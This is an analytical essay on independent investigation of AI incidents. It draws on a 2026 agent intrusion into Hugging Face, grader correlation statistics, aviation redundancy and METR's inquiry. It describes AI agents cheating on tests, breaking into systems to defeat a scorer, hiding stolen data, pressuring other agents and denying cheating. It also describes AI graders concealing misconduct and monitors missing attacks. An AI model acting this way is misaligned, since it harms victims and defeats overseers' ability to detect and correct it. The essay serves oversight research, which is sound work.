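Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that developers don't have to rely on what AI systems want, because they can train many candidates and select the ones that raise convincing objections to other systems' proposals. A model that keeps quiet to help another would do badly in that competition. This seems a good answer where people can check the objections. It is less helpful for motives, because nobody has confirmed answers about why a model acted, and training might reward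 an investigator for persuasive accusations instead of true ones.

The mislabelling experiments point to a different weakness in Drexler's approach. Limits on memory and communication make it harder for models to reach an agreement, but the Claude graders acted without one. Each decided alone, in a single call, with no promise from the model it was helping. If several investigators share the same values, they can all hide the same incident without colluding.

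The mathematics is the same as for programs that fail together, with concealment in place of error. Suppose investigators conceal 10% of cases on average. If the risk is the same in every case, five of them all conceal only one case in 100,000. Now suppose that the same average comes mostly from a tenth of cases, in which each investigator has a 90% chance of concealing the truth because the model acted on a value they all hold. All five then conceal 5.9% of cases, or about 5,900 times as many. (These numbers are made up.)

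Drexler's condition that the systems have different goals therefore matters more than the number of systems. The results so far give some evidence that models from different developers do have different goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never mislabelled the refusals that Claude graders protected, and no Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment that Gemini did. But the researchers developed each scenario partly by testing particular models, so their choice of models may explain some of the contrast. A fairer test would give every model the same wide range of causes and measure which ones it lies for.

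## Does it help to use models from other developers?

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It turned to GLM-5.2 after the first models it tried wouldn't examine the evidence. Independence wasn't the reason, since nobody at Hugging Face knew yet whose model had attacked them. GLM-5.2 did well at tasks whose results were easy to check, but the attackers' motive is still in dispute. A developer with more time could ask several companies' models, though their combined answers are usually weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

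### The blocked requests

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for AI developers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attackers got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, then stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. A language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, adds that the alert's priority was too low to page the staff on call, which delayed their response.

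The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, and staff first tried to analyse it with leading commercial models. This required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT consultancy noze, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

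The filters may have been working as intended. In a June statement quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic said it had deliberately set its filters to trigger on some requests "that we know are likely benign". This is a reasonable way to make attacks harder, but it also blocks people who are investigating an attack.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no provider could block it. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

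Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that could easily have been the attacker itself. In its first disclosure, the company said the attacking model might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Preparing two models from different developers would be safer, because a victim may not learn which model attacked it until the investigation is over.

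### What GLM-5.2 reconstructed

Much of the evidence came from the attacking agents' own logs. The agents had taken over another organisation's test machine and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the logs from that machine and matched them against its own records. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length from the resulting account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

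The agents had hidden much of their data by cutting it into pieces, scrambling it with a key and compressing it. GLM-5.2 worked out the method and found the key, which the agents had left in their own logs. Decoding the data turned up about four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had. Hugging Face also used its AI agents to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity.

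The model's decoding is much easier to check than its decisions about which actions were only decoys. The wrong key produces gibberish, so readable text is good evidence that the model found the right key, whichever developer built the model. Identifying decoys takes judgement, and if GLM-5.2 mistook a real theft for a decoy, the decoded text would look just as convincing. People would have to check a sample of those decisions to learn how often the model got them wrong.

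### What others have confirmed

The best confirmation came on 20 July, before the two companies had combined their findings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff were following up an alert on their own network when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. The companies had found the same details in different records, which is strong evidence that this part of the reconstruction is right.

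Later agreement between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts is weaker evidence because the two are not fully independent. OpenAI (2026) reports in an update to its July disclosure that it contributed to Hugging Face's account. But OpenAI's technical report adds, from the company's own records, that the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

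According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its source code, but OpenAI's report describes agents modifying a private repository and proposing a change on a branch that no longer exists. This apparent conflict still needs explaining, though both accounts could be true if the review considered only what was left afterwards.

The larger disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the hacking test they were taking. METR, which could read the agents' chains of thought, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers the test asked for, but they thought the scorer would reject any answer obtained improperly. That makes METR's explanation more plausible, since stolen answers alone wouldn't have solved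 their problem.

METR reached this conclusion with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. GLM-5.2 was the more independent investigator, but it had much poorer evidence about what the agents were thinking. Hugging Face's account refers to a single "agent", while METR counted about 700. Elastic, a security company, reports that Hugging Face's staff noticed the attacker repeating commands that had already worked. They thought that either several agents were working in parallel or one had lost track of what it had done. A different investigator probably couldn't tell which was true without OpenAI's transcripts, which could settle the question.

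Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic experts, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but these specialists' work is hard to assess. A company's statement that it hired someone to check its work is much weaker evidence than the checker's own report. In its summary of the July account, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as missing.

The most promising material for such a check comes from HiddenLayer, a security company that was monitoring public repositories during the attack. HiddenLayer reports in *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* that it found 547 files the agents had left in two repositories and retrieved 510 of them. The files include the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen data. Because HiddenLayer collected them separately, investigators could use them to test what GLM-5.2 decoded. Elastic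 has also replayed the attack, but it used public reports and mock data, so its replay can't confirm what happened.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Hugging Face relied mainly on one outside model. A developer might instead ask several models to score the same transcript and average their scores. If the models' errors are independent and each has variance σ², averaging n scores reduces the error variance to σ²/n.

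If the errors are correlated, the average improves more slowly. Write ρ for the average correlation between two graders' errors. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

This equals the variance from a smaller number of independent graders, called the effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine graders with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps. A hundred such graders would be equivalent to 1.98, and the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

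The next table applies the formula to some of the correlations reported in the section on whether different models make the same mistakes.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number | Most that any number of such models could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as graders | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Five small open-weight models as graders | 0.20 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Fifteen small models estimating quantities | 0.60 to 0.69 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
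| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that every grader's errors are about the same size and that every score gets the same weight. If one grader is much worse than another, averaging their scores can be less accurate than using the better grader alone. With two graders and ρ = 0.5, this happens once the worse grader's typical error is more than about 30% larger than the better grader's.

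It also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If a persuasive excuse in a transcript leads every grader to rate the behaviour two points less serious than it was, the average will be two points too low however many graders there are. Finally, ρ must be measured on cases like the ones under investigation. A correlation measured on exam questions may be a poor guide to how correlated the models' errors are when they grade the transcript of a break-in.

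### A panel or one strong grader?

A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. The five small models in the table made fairly independent errors, but each was right only 66% of the time. Even if their errors had been completely independent, a majority vote would have been right about 78% of the time. Each of the three leading models, on its own, was right at least 91% of the time.

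A panel of weaker models can outperform a stronger single model when the gap in ability is smaller. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) compared a panel of small models from different families with a single large model. Across six datasets, the panel did better at less than a seventh of the cost, and it was less biased towards any one model's answers. Those models are now very old, and the task was grading answers to questions, which is easier than investigating an incident. In the 2026 study of programs by twelve language models, the best pair was right slightly less often than the best single model.

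Combining several strong models is more promising, but the gain depends on more than how correlated each pair's errors are. For example, if three graders are each wrong on 8% of cases and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.56, close to the figures for Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, any two are both wrong on about 4.8% of cases. If the third is also wrong on all of those cases, a majority vote is wrong 4.8% of the time, clearly better than one grader's 8%. But if each pair's shared errors mostly fall on different cases, the vote can be wrong as often as 11.2% of the time, which is worse than using one grader. If the graders' errors were independent, the vote would be wrong 1.8% of the time.

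The same three graders are more useful for deciding which cases a person should read. They disagree on just under 10% of cases. If someone reviews all of those and gets them right, the only remaining errors are the cases that all three graders get wrong. These make up 1.5% to 4.8% of the total, depending on the version of the example, compared with 8% for a single grader. In an investigation, I expect the main benefit of a mixed panel to be choosing cases for human review.

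### When developers test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test its models properly. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 compared well with Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, but gave fewer wrong answers as a result.

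The exercise showed that competitors can cooperate on this, and it gave each company results from tests it hadn't designed or trained against. But both companies were testing models in situations they had set up themselves, which differs from explaining an incident. Neither measured whether a rival's model finds more in a transcript than a related model does, so the exercise can't show how much of the benefit came from a different model and how much from different tests.

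The best reason to expect different models to help is the mislabelling study in the previous section, where graders from other developers correctly labelled most of the refusals that Claude graders misreported. Another developer's model might also misreport results to protect certain causes, but those causes may differ from Claude's.

Some evidence suggests, however, that a model from the same developer can recognise dangerous behaviour when it is set up to look for it. OpenAI uses a language model to review risky actions by its coding agents before they run. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tried this system on some of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. But these experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI already knew the runs were bad.

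### The price of an outside investigator

An outside model may simply be worse at the job. In the earlier worked example, a related investigator missed 9.8% of ordinary cases but 66% of the incidents. Suppose an outside model is just as accurate on ordinary cases, and its errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with those of the model under investigation. It would miss about 37% of the incidents. If it missed 20% of ordinary cases instead, it would miss about 56% of the incidents, and most of the advantage would be gone. At 26%, it would do no better than the related model. (These numbers are made up, but they show why an outside investigator needs to be fairly good as well as different.)

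Safety filters can force investigators to use a weaker model. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Opus 4.6 may miss things that a newer model would find, but the newer model can't help if it refuses to read the evidence.

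The filters can hinder even investigators working on a developer's premises. They hindered METR at OpenAI until the company provided access to Sol without its cybersecurity filters. METR called this access crucial for its work. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders better access to its models, but only after the attack. In both cases, removing the obstacle was up to the company whose models had caused the incident. An open-weight model avoids this dependence, but the victim needs the hardware and staff to run it, which Hugging Face had and many companies lack.

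Confidentiality is a problem for developers as well as victims. A transcript can contain stolen passwords, customers' data and details of how a company trains its models. OpenAI limited METR to publishing 30 raw excerpts from its models' chains of thought, to protect its intellectual property. A company that careful is unlikely to send thousands of complete transcripts to a competitor's servers. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, or let an outside group bring one in. Removing names and passwords first would be simpler, but after a break-in the investigator may need to trace them.

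Models from different companies can also share a lineage, as discussed in the section on shared mistakes, so it would be sensible to measure how often two models fail on the same cases before relying on them as separate checks.

### Teams that check less

Investigators may work less carefully in a group than they would alone, which the discussion so far has not taken into account. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on software and consulting tasks, and found that the teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on to someone else.

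If each investigator works less hard because the other is there, most of the benefit of adding a second could be lost. Suppose one investigator working alone catches 80% of incidents. Two that work just as hard, with independent errors, would together catch 96%. If each works less hard and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, barely more than one did alone. If each catches less than about 55%, the pair does worse than a single investigator. Correlated errors would lower all the figures for pairs.

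Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. Naming an agent as the safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Both changes make it clearer whose job it is to deal with a problem, or what the team has to check.

The agents in the study were doing ordinary work rather than investigating an incident, so the size of the effect may differ for investigators. But real AI investigations already use teams. METR's Sol agents often managed large groups of subordinate agents, each handling part of the analysis. Every agent in such a group could skip comparing the transcript with the network logs because it assumes another agent has done it.

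A panel can avoid part of this problem if its members work separately and give their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Whoever runs the panel doesn't need to tell them how many others are reading the same transcript. If the records are too long for one model and the members have to work together, someone should assign each file and each check to a particular agent, and make one agent responsible for reporting what nobody has examined. These assignments are still needed when the models come from different developers, because a team of models from five companies can still leave the same log unread.

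## What else can make investigators miss different things?

Models from different developers can share blind spots, and a developer may not want to send its transcripts to a competitor. Aircraft makers faced a similar risk of shared mistakes when they put computers in charge of flight controls. Airbus and Boeing decided in advance what had to differ, rather than relying only on separate programmers to make different mistakes. The organiser of an investigation can likewise decide how the investigators' evidence, methods and instructions will differ, even if every investigator is a copy of one model.

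### Leaving teams apart or making them differ

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two kinds of flight-control computer, built around different processors. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) explain in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that each computer has one channel that controls the aircraft and another that monitors the first. The two kinds of computer run four different programs, one for each channel of each kind. As on the A310, a computer disconnects itself if its two programs disagree for too long, and another computer takes over.

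Airbus also gave the two kinds of computer different specifications. One kind runs the elaborate functions, such as the protections that prevent a stall. The other does less, which *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* says makes it more robust. A mistake in an elaborate function can't affect a computer that lacks that function.

At first, the two design teams chose their electronic components independently. As the number of suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to pick some of the same parts by chance, so Airbus had them agree to use different ones. Traverse and colleagues call this a move from "random" to managed dissimilarity. The teams have to talk to each other, which N-version programming forbids, but only to agree on what they will do differently.

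Using different computers has helped in service. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both of the more elaborate computers, because one batch contained a part that couldn't withstand the specified temperatures. The simpler computers took over. On an A340 flight, an unusual hardware fault temporarily stopped all three primary computers. Both were hardware failures, so they are better evidence for using different parts than for writing different programs.

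Software can also stop several computers of the same kind. In June 2020, an A330 lost all three primary computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, which also disabled its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Nobody had seen this problem in more than 8.7 million earlier flights with the software.

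There is some evidence that forcing programmers to work differently changes which mistakes they make. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Using different languages made the programs more diverse. For example, people were more likely to get one common kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal. But the programmers were mostly hobbyists, and professional aircraft programmers may not make the same mistakes.

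### What the aircraft computers still shared

The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers. Each contains three different processors, which need different compilers (the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor). Boeing found it harder to make the software different. On an earlier project, its separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence.

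Accounts differ on what Boeing did next. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the 777's software, all in the language Ada. Bernd, a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, writes that Boeing tried isolated teams and then gave them up. Ashmore and colleagues agree that most of the difference between the three processors' results comes from the hardware and compilers.

Boeing's Y. C. Yeh, quoted by Bernd, explained that in Boeing's experience, errors most often came from requirements that were wrong or that programmers had misread. Close contact between programmers and the engineers who write the requirements reduces misreadings, but isolated teams can't have that contact. Isolation also doesn't help when every team is given the same wrong requirement.

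Other projects had the same trouble with specifications. Bishop describes an experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program. The specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. By then, programmers had caught most of their own mistakes but few of the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities in the specification.

In 1993, an A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. *Airbus fcs* (Sommerville, 2004) attributes the accident to the specification. The braking systems would not engage until specified conditions showed that the aircraft was on the ground, and its landing on a wet runway didn't meet those conditions for several seconds. Programs that correctly apply the same bad condition will all give the same result, however many there are.

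An investigator's specification includes the definition of an incident and the rules about what the agent had permission to do. If the organiser tells every investigator that an agent may use any system it can reach, they will all excuse a break-in, even if they are different models and read different evidence. Giving each investigator its own definition isn't a good solution, because they could then disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Bishop raises the same concern about giving programming teams different specifications.

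Bishop suggests introducing the difference at a higher level instead. A nuclear plant, for example, can stop a reaction with control rods or with boron in the water, so an error in the requirements for one doesn't disable the other. The closest equivalent in an investigation is to ask the owner of the affected system whether they gave permission, since their answer doesn't depend on the organiser's rules.

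### Different evidence

Ashmore and colleagues use the term "data diversity" for giving copies of the same program different inputs, such as readings from sensors on different parts of an aircraft. Many software faults affect only a small range of inputs, so slightly different readings may trigger a fault in one copy but not in another. The benefit is limited because the sensors measure the same flight. If a program fails whenever the aircraft breaks the sound barrier, every copy will fail at about the same time.

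Records of an incident can differ much more than two sensor readings do. One copy of an investigating model could read the transcript without the chain of thought, another the network logs, and a third the victim's own records. The model under investigation didn't write the network logs, so an investigator that reads only those can't be fooled by its excuses or by commands it spoofed. The best evidence that the choice of records matters is that Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the chain of thought.

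Asking the model under investigation for its own explanation adds less, because the explanation comes from the same source and may be false. When AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Network logs don't prevent other errors. They can show that an agent connected to a server, but not whether it had permission or what it was trying to do. Two investigators with the same wrong idea of what was permitted will both excuse the connection. If nobody logged the traffic, an investigator that depends on those logs will miss the incident. The chain of thought can also be the only clue to harm, as it was for the monitor that caught Anthropic's research model, so it makes more sense to withhold it from only some investigators than to delete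 it.

Transcripts are also becoming less informative. In December 2026, AISI reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to a Chinese news article about the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

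This will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a chain of thought to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which developers have good reason to keep improving. Both studies use indirect measures, and solving a maths problem isn't the same as planning a break-in. But a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning could presumably also choose a shortcut without writing down why. That would leave less evidence for an investigator that reads only transcripts, but wouldn't affect one that reads network logs.

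### Different methods

Investigators can also use different methods to examine the evidence. Each method in the table avoids an error that several language models reading the same transcript might share.

| Method | Shared error it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as a list of permitted addresses | Accepting a persuasive excuse | Actions that the author of the rule didn't foresee |
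| Rerunning the model with one change | Trusting the model's account of its reasons | Testing the wrong change, or grading the results badly |
| Examining activations | Overlooking what the model didn't write down | Fabricated or ambiguous translations |
| Human reading | Blind spots that only language models have | Persuasive text, fatigue and small samples |

Fixed rules take so little computation that they can be applied to every record, and they have a good record of detecting incidents. A security alert exposed the attack that AISI's agent made in July, and AISI describes another case in which an alert went off after a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. For example, a rule that checks an agent's requests for blocked addresses will miss an address hidden behind a link-shortening service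 like those Claude used in one of Anthropic's October cases.

Reruns have the strongest evidence for finding causes, because they overturned Anthropic's first diagnosis. They are slower than rules and can only start after someone has noticed the incident. The original problem also returns if a related model grades the results. A fixed rule can often grade them instead, for example by checking whether the agent uploaded a file.

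The evidence for activations is more limited. Zheng and colleagues trained their classifiers on activations using labelled examples, which an investigator of a new kind of incident doesn't have. Tools that translate activations into words don't need labelled examples, but they rely on a language model that can make the same mistakes as the other investigators.

People judge differently from models, which helped in Anthropic's blind test with the saboteurs but didn't stop its staff from accepting Mythos 5's excuses in July. A person who reads the same persuasive chain of thought as an investigating model isn't a very independent check on that model. They would be more useful if they read the logs and formed a view before opening the transcript.

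These results come from separate tests, so they don't show how often two methods would miss the same incident. Littlewood and colleagues still come closest to measuring this. They found that adding a tester to a reader helped more than adding a second reader, although testers did worse on their own. A weak method can therefore be a good second method if it finds things that are hard to find with the main one.

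### Different instructions and separate work

Changing the instructions is the easiest way to vary an investigation. One investigator could look for any action taken without explicit permission, another could list every outside system the agent contacted, and a third could assume that someone was harmed and try to find out how. This might prevent errors that come from framing the question in one way, but it can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge. If the model can't recognize that a certain command deletes backups, it will overlook the command under all three instructions.

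The evidence on instructions is mixed. Changing the prompt hardly helped in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, but changing what an auditor knew beforehand made a large difference in Slater and colleagues' study. The likely explanation is that instructions can help a lot when they send an investigator to look for something else, but do little when they only reword the request.

Keeping investigators from seeing each other's conclusions makes them less likely to leave checks to one another. It also prevents one early guess from becoming everyone's answer, which is why pooling separate runs helped so much in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Separation doesn't help with an error that each investigator would have made alone, and copies of one model may all make the same early guess.

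If five copies each choose their own starting hypothesis, several may choose the same one, just as the two design teams picked the same components. A coordinator can apply Airbus's managed dissimilarity by giving each copy a different hypothesis, such as an ambiguous instruction, a faulty tool, a web page with hidden commands, or a deliberate choice by the agent. The coordinator still needs at least one investigator with no assigned hypothesis, because the true cause may not be among the assigned hypotheses.

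When investigators ask what a rule means, the organiser faces the same problem as Boeing. An answer sent to everyone corrects a misreading, but it can also spread the organiser's own mistake to the whole team. Answering is usually still better, since investigators who don't understand the rules are of little use. The organiser can record the answers so that someone outside the investigation can check them.

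How the organiser handles disagreements also matters. Bishop compares experiments in which researchers ran several versions of a program against each other to find faults. In one, the researchers examined all three programs whenever any of them disagreed, and found 31 of 33 faults. In two others, a fault counted as found only if the majority was right, and the researchers found 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. The programs differed between experiments, so the voting rule may not explain the whole gap.

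### Planting incidents

Aviation guidance treats the use of different software as an extra precaution, partly because engineers usually can't measure how much protection it gives. Nuclear regulators quoted by Ashmore and colleagues say that choices about how to force diversity rest on engineering judgement, with only limited support from research. AI investigators fail often enough for a developer to measure how much protection diversity gives.

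The simplest way to check whether investigators miss different things is to plant incidents among the real records and count how many they all miss. Suppose a developer plants 100 incidents. Investigator A misses 20, investigator B misses 25, and both miss the same 15. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 5 (20% × 25% of 100). They share three times as many, so B is a much weaker check on A than you would expect from B's own score. The developer can then replace B with an investigator that uses other evidence or another method, and see whether the number of shared misses falls.

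Even if the investigators together find all 100 planted incidents, the true share of such incidents that they all miss could still be as high as about 3%.

The planted incidents have to appear in every kind of record. If someone adds a break-in only to the transcript, an investigator that reads network logs has nothing to find and will look worse than it is. It is better to let an agent carry out the break-in inside a sealed test network, so that the logs, files and transcript all come from the same event. The investigators also shouldn't be able to tell planted cases from real ones, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

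The main danger is that planted cases are easier than real ones. People tend to plant incidents they can imagine, and real incidents often go unnoticed because nobody imagined them. In the made-up example from the section on the difficulty function, each investigator misses 2% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. If all the planted cases are easy, two investigators will both miss four in 10,000 of them. But most of the real incidents in that example are hard, so they would both miss about half of all the real incidents.

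*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar gap in a real monitor. In an AISI study, the monitor looked almost perfect in standard tests but missed nearly a quarter of harmful actions in harder ones.

Using real cases instead of invented ones helps only partly. AISI estimated how much one of its monitors missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It still describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because the examples wouldn't include cheating that people also tend to overlook. Real incidents that an earlier search missed, such as the fourth one at Anthropic, are a better source. But there are few of these, and once a developer publishes a transcript, later models may learn the answer in training.

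### Estimating what nobody found

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate the number of undiscovered incidents without planting any. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If 60% of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, the ecologists assume that this batch contains about 60% of all the fish.

For investigators, the incidents that A finds are the marked fish. Suppose A finds 40 incidents and B finds 30, with 24 in common. B has found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all incidents, its 30 imply a total of 50:

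estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different incidents, so about 4 remain. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate uncertain. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to about 56.

The most important assumption is that A and B find incidents independently. Suppose there are 20 more incidents that neither can recognise, perhaps because both models treat a password left in a public file as free to use. The true total is now 70, and 24 incidents remain undiscovered. But A still finds 40, B still finds 30, and they have 24 in common. The estimate is still 50, because incidents that neither can find don't change any of the numbers in the formula.

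The estimate can be badly wrong even when every incident has some chance of discovery. Take 100 incidents in the proportions of the made-up example, with 82 hard and 18 easy. Each investigator finds 20% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy ones, or about 34 in total. They have about 21 in common, mostly easy ones. The formula gives an estimate of 34 × 34 / 21, or about 55 incidents overall. The investigators have found 47 between them, so the estimate implies that about 8 remain, when 53 do. A larger overlap lowers the estimate of how many remain, and here the overlap is large because both investigators find the easy incidents, not because they have found nearly everything.

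Investigators that use different evidence make this less likely, because an incident that is easy to see in a transcript may be hard to see in a log. But they can make the estimate too high instead. If A mostly finds incidents that appear in transcripts and B mostly finds those that appear in logs, they will have few in common. With only 12 in common instead of 24, the formula gives 100. A low estimate from two similar models is therefore a weak reason to stop searching, though a high estimate is a good reason to continue.

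False alarms and errors in matching findings also distort the result. If A's 40 findings include 10 harmless runs that B correctly ignores, the formula counts them as incidents that B missed. People need to confirm the findings first and decide which describe the same event. With a third investigator, they can check whether some pairs' findings overlap more than others, but adding more investigators can't reveal a blind spot they all share.

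To estimate how many incidents the investigators missed, the developer needs a list of incidents that didn't come from them. It could have people examine by hand a random sample of runs with unexpected outside traffic, much as METR sampled the agents' message board, or it could collect reports from victims. It could then check how many of those incidents the investigators had already found. If they had found only seven of ten, they probably missed other incidents of the same kind. Victims overlook incidents too, as at least two did in Anthropic's July cases.

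## Who should run the investigation, and with what access?

Whoever runs an investigation chooses the questions, the records and the models used to analyze them. In most of the 2026 incidents, the developer whose model caused the incident made many of these choices itself. A developer has an interest in a mild diagnosis, even if it uses a competitor's model to investigate. Outside investigators have different motives, but they usually depend on the developer for evidence and sometimes for the model that analyzes it.

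### What METR proposed in July

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed how to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading these investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

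Some of METR's questions are about what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The remaining questions are about causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and about whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

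To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with a model. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

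Permission to run the models is probably the most valuable item on this list. Anthropic overturned its first diagnosis mainly by rerunning its models on edited transcripts, which an outside team that can only read transcripts can't do.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

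1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program. The next table compares METR's July proposal with the access and scope described in METR's report on the attack.

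| METR's July proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, no for the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing small pieces |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Look for a wider pattern of incidents | Out of scope |
| Ask whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |
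| Trace the behaviour to its training | Out of scope |
| Judge the planned fixes | Out of scope |

The team still learned a lot about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours, they could generate the answers they needed, but they kept going because they expected a model to read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up.

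One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents recruited others that were running out of budget, pressing them to sacrifice their own tasks in risky experiments. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of warning a person and found between three and six, none of which did so.

### What more access changed

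METR's conclusions depended heavily on which transcripts it could see. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 and then another 200, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR checked a sample of messages from the agents' board and found that it had no transcripts for most of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited METR back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of these.

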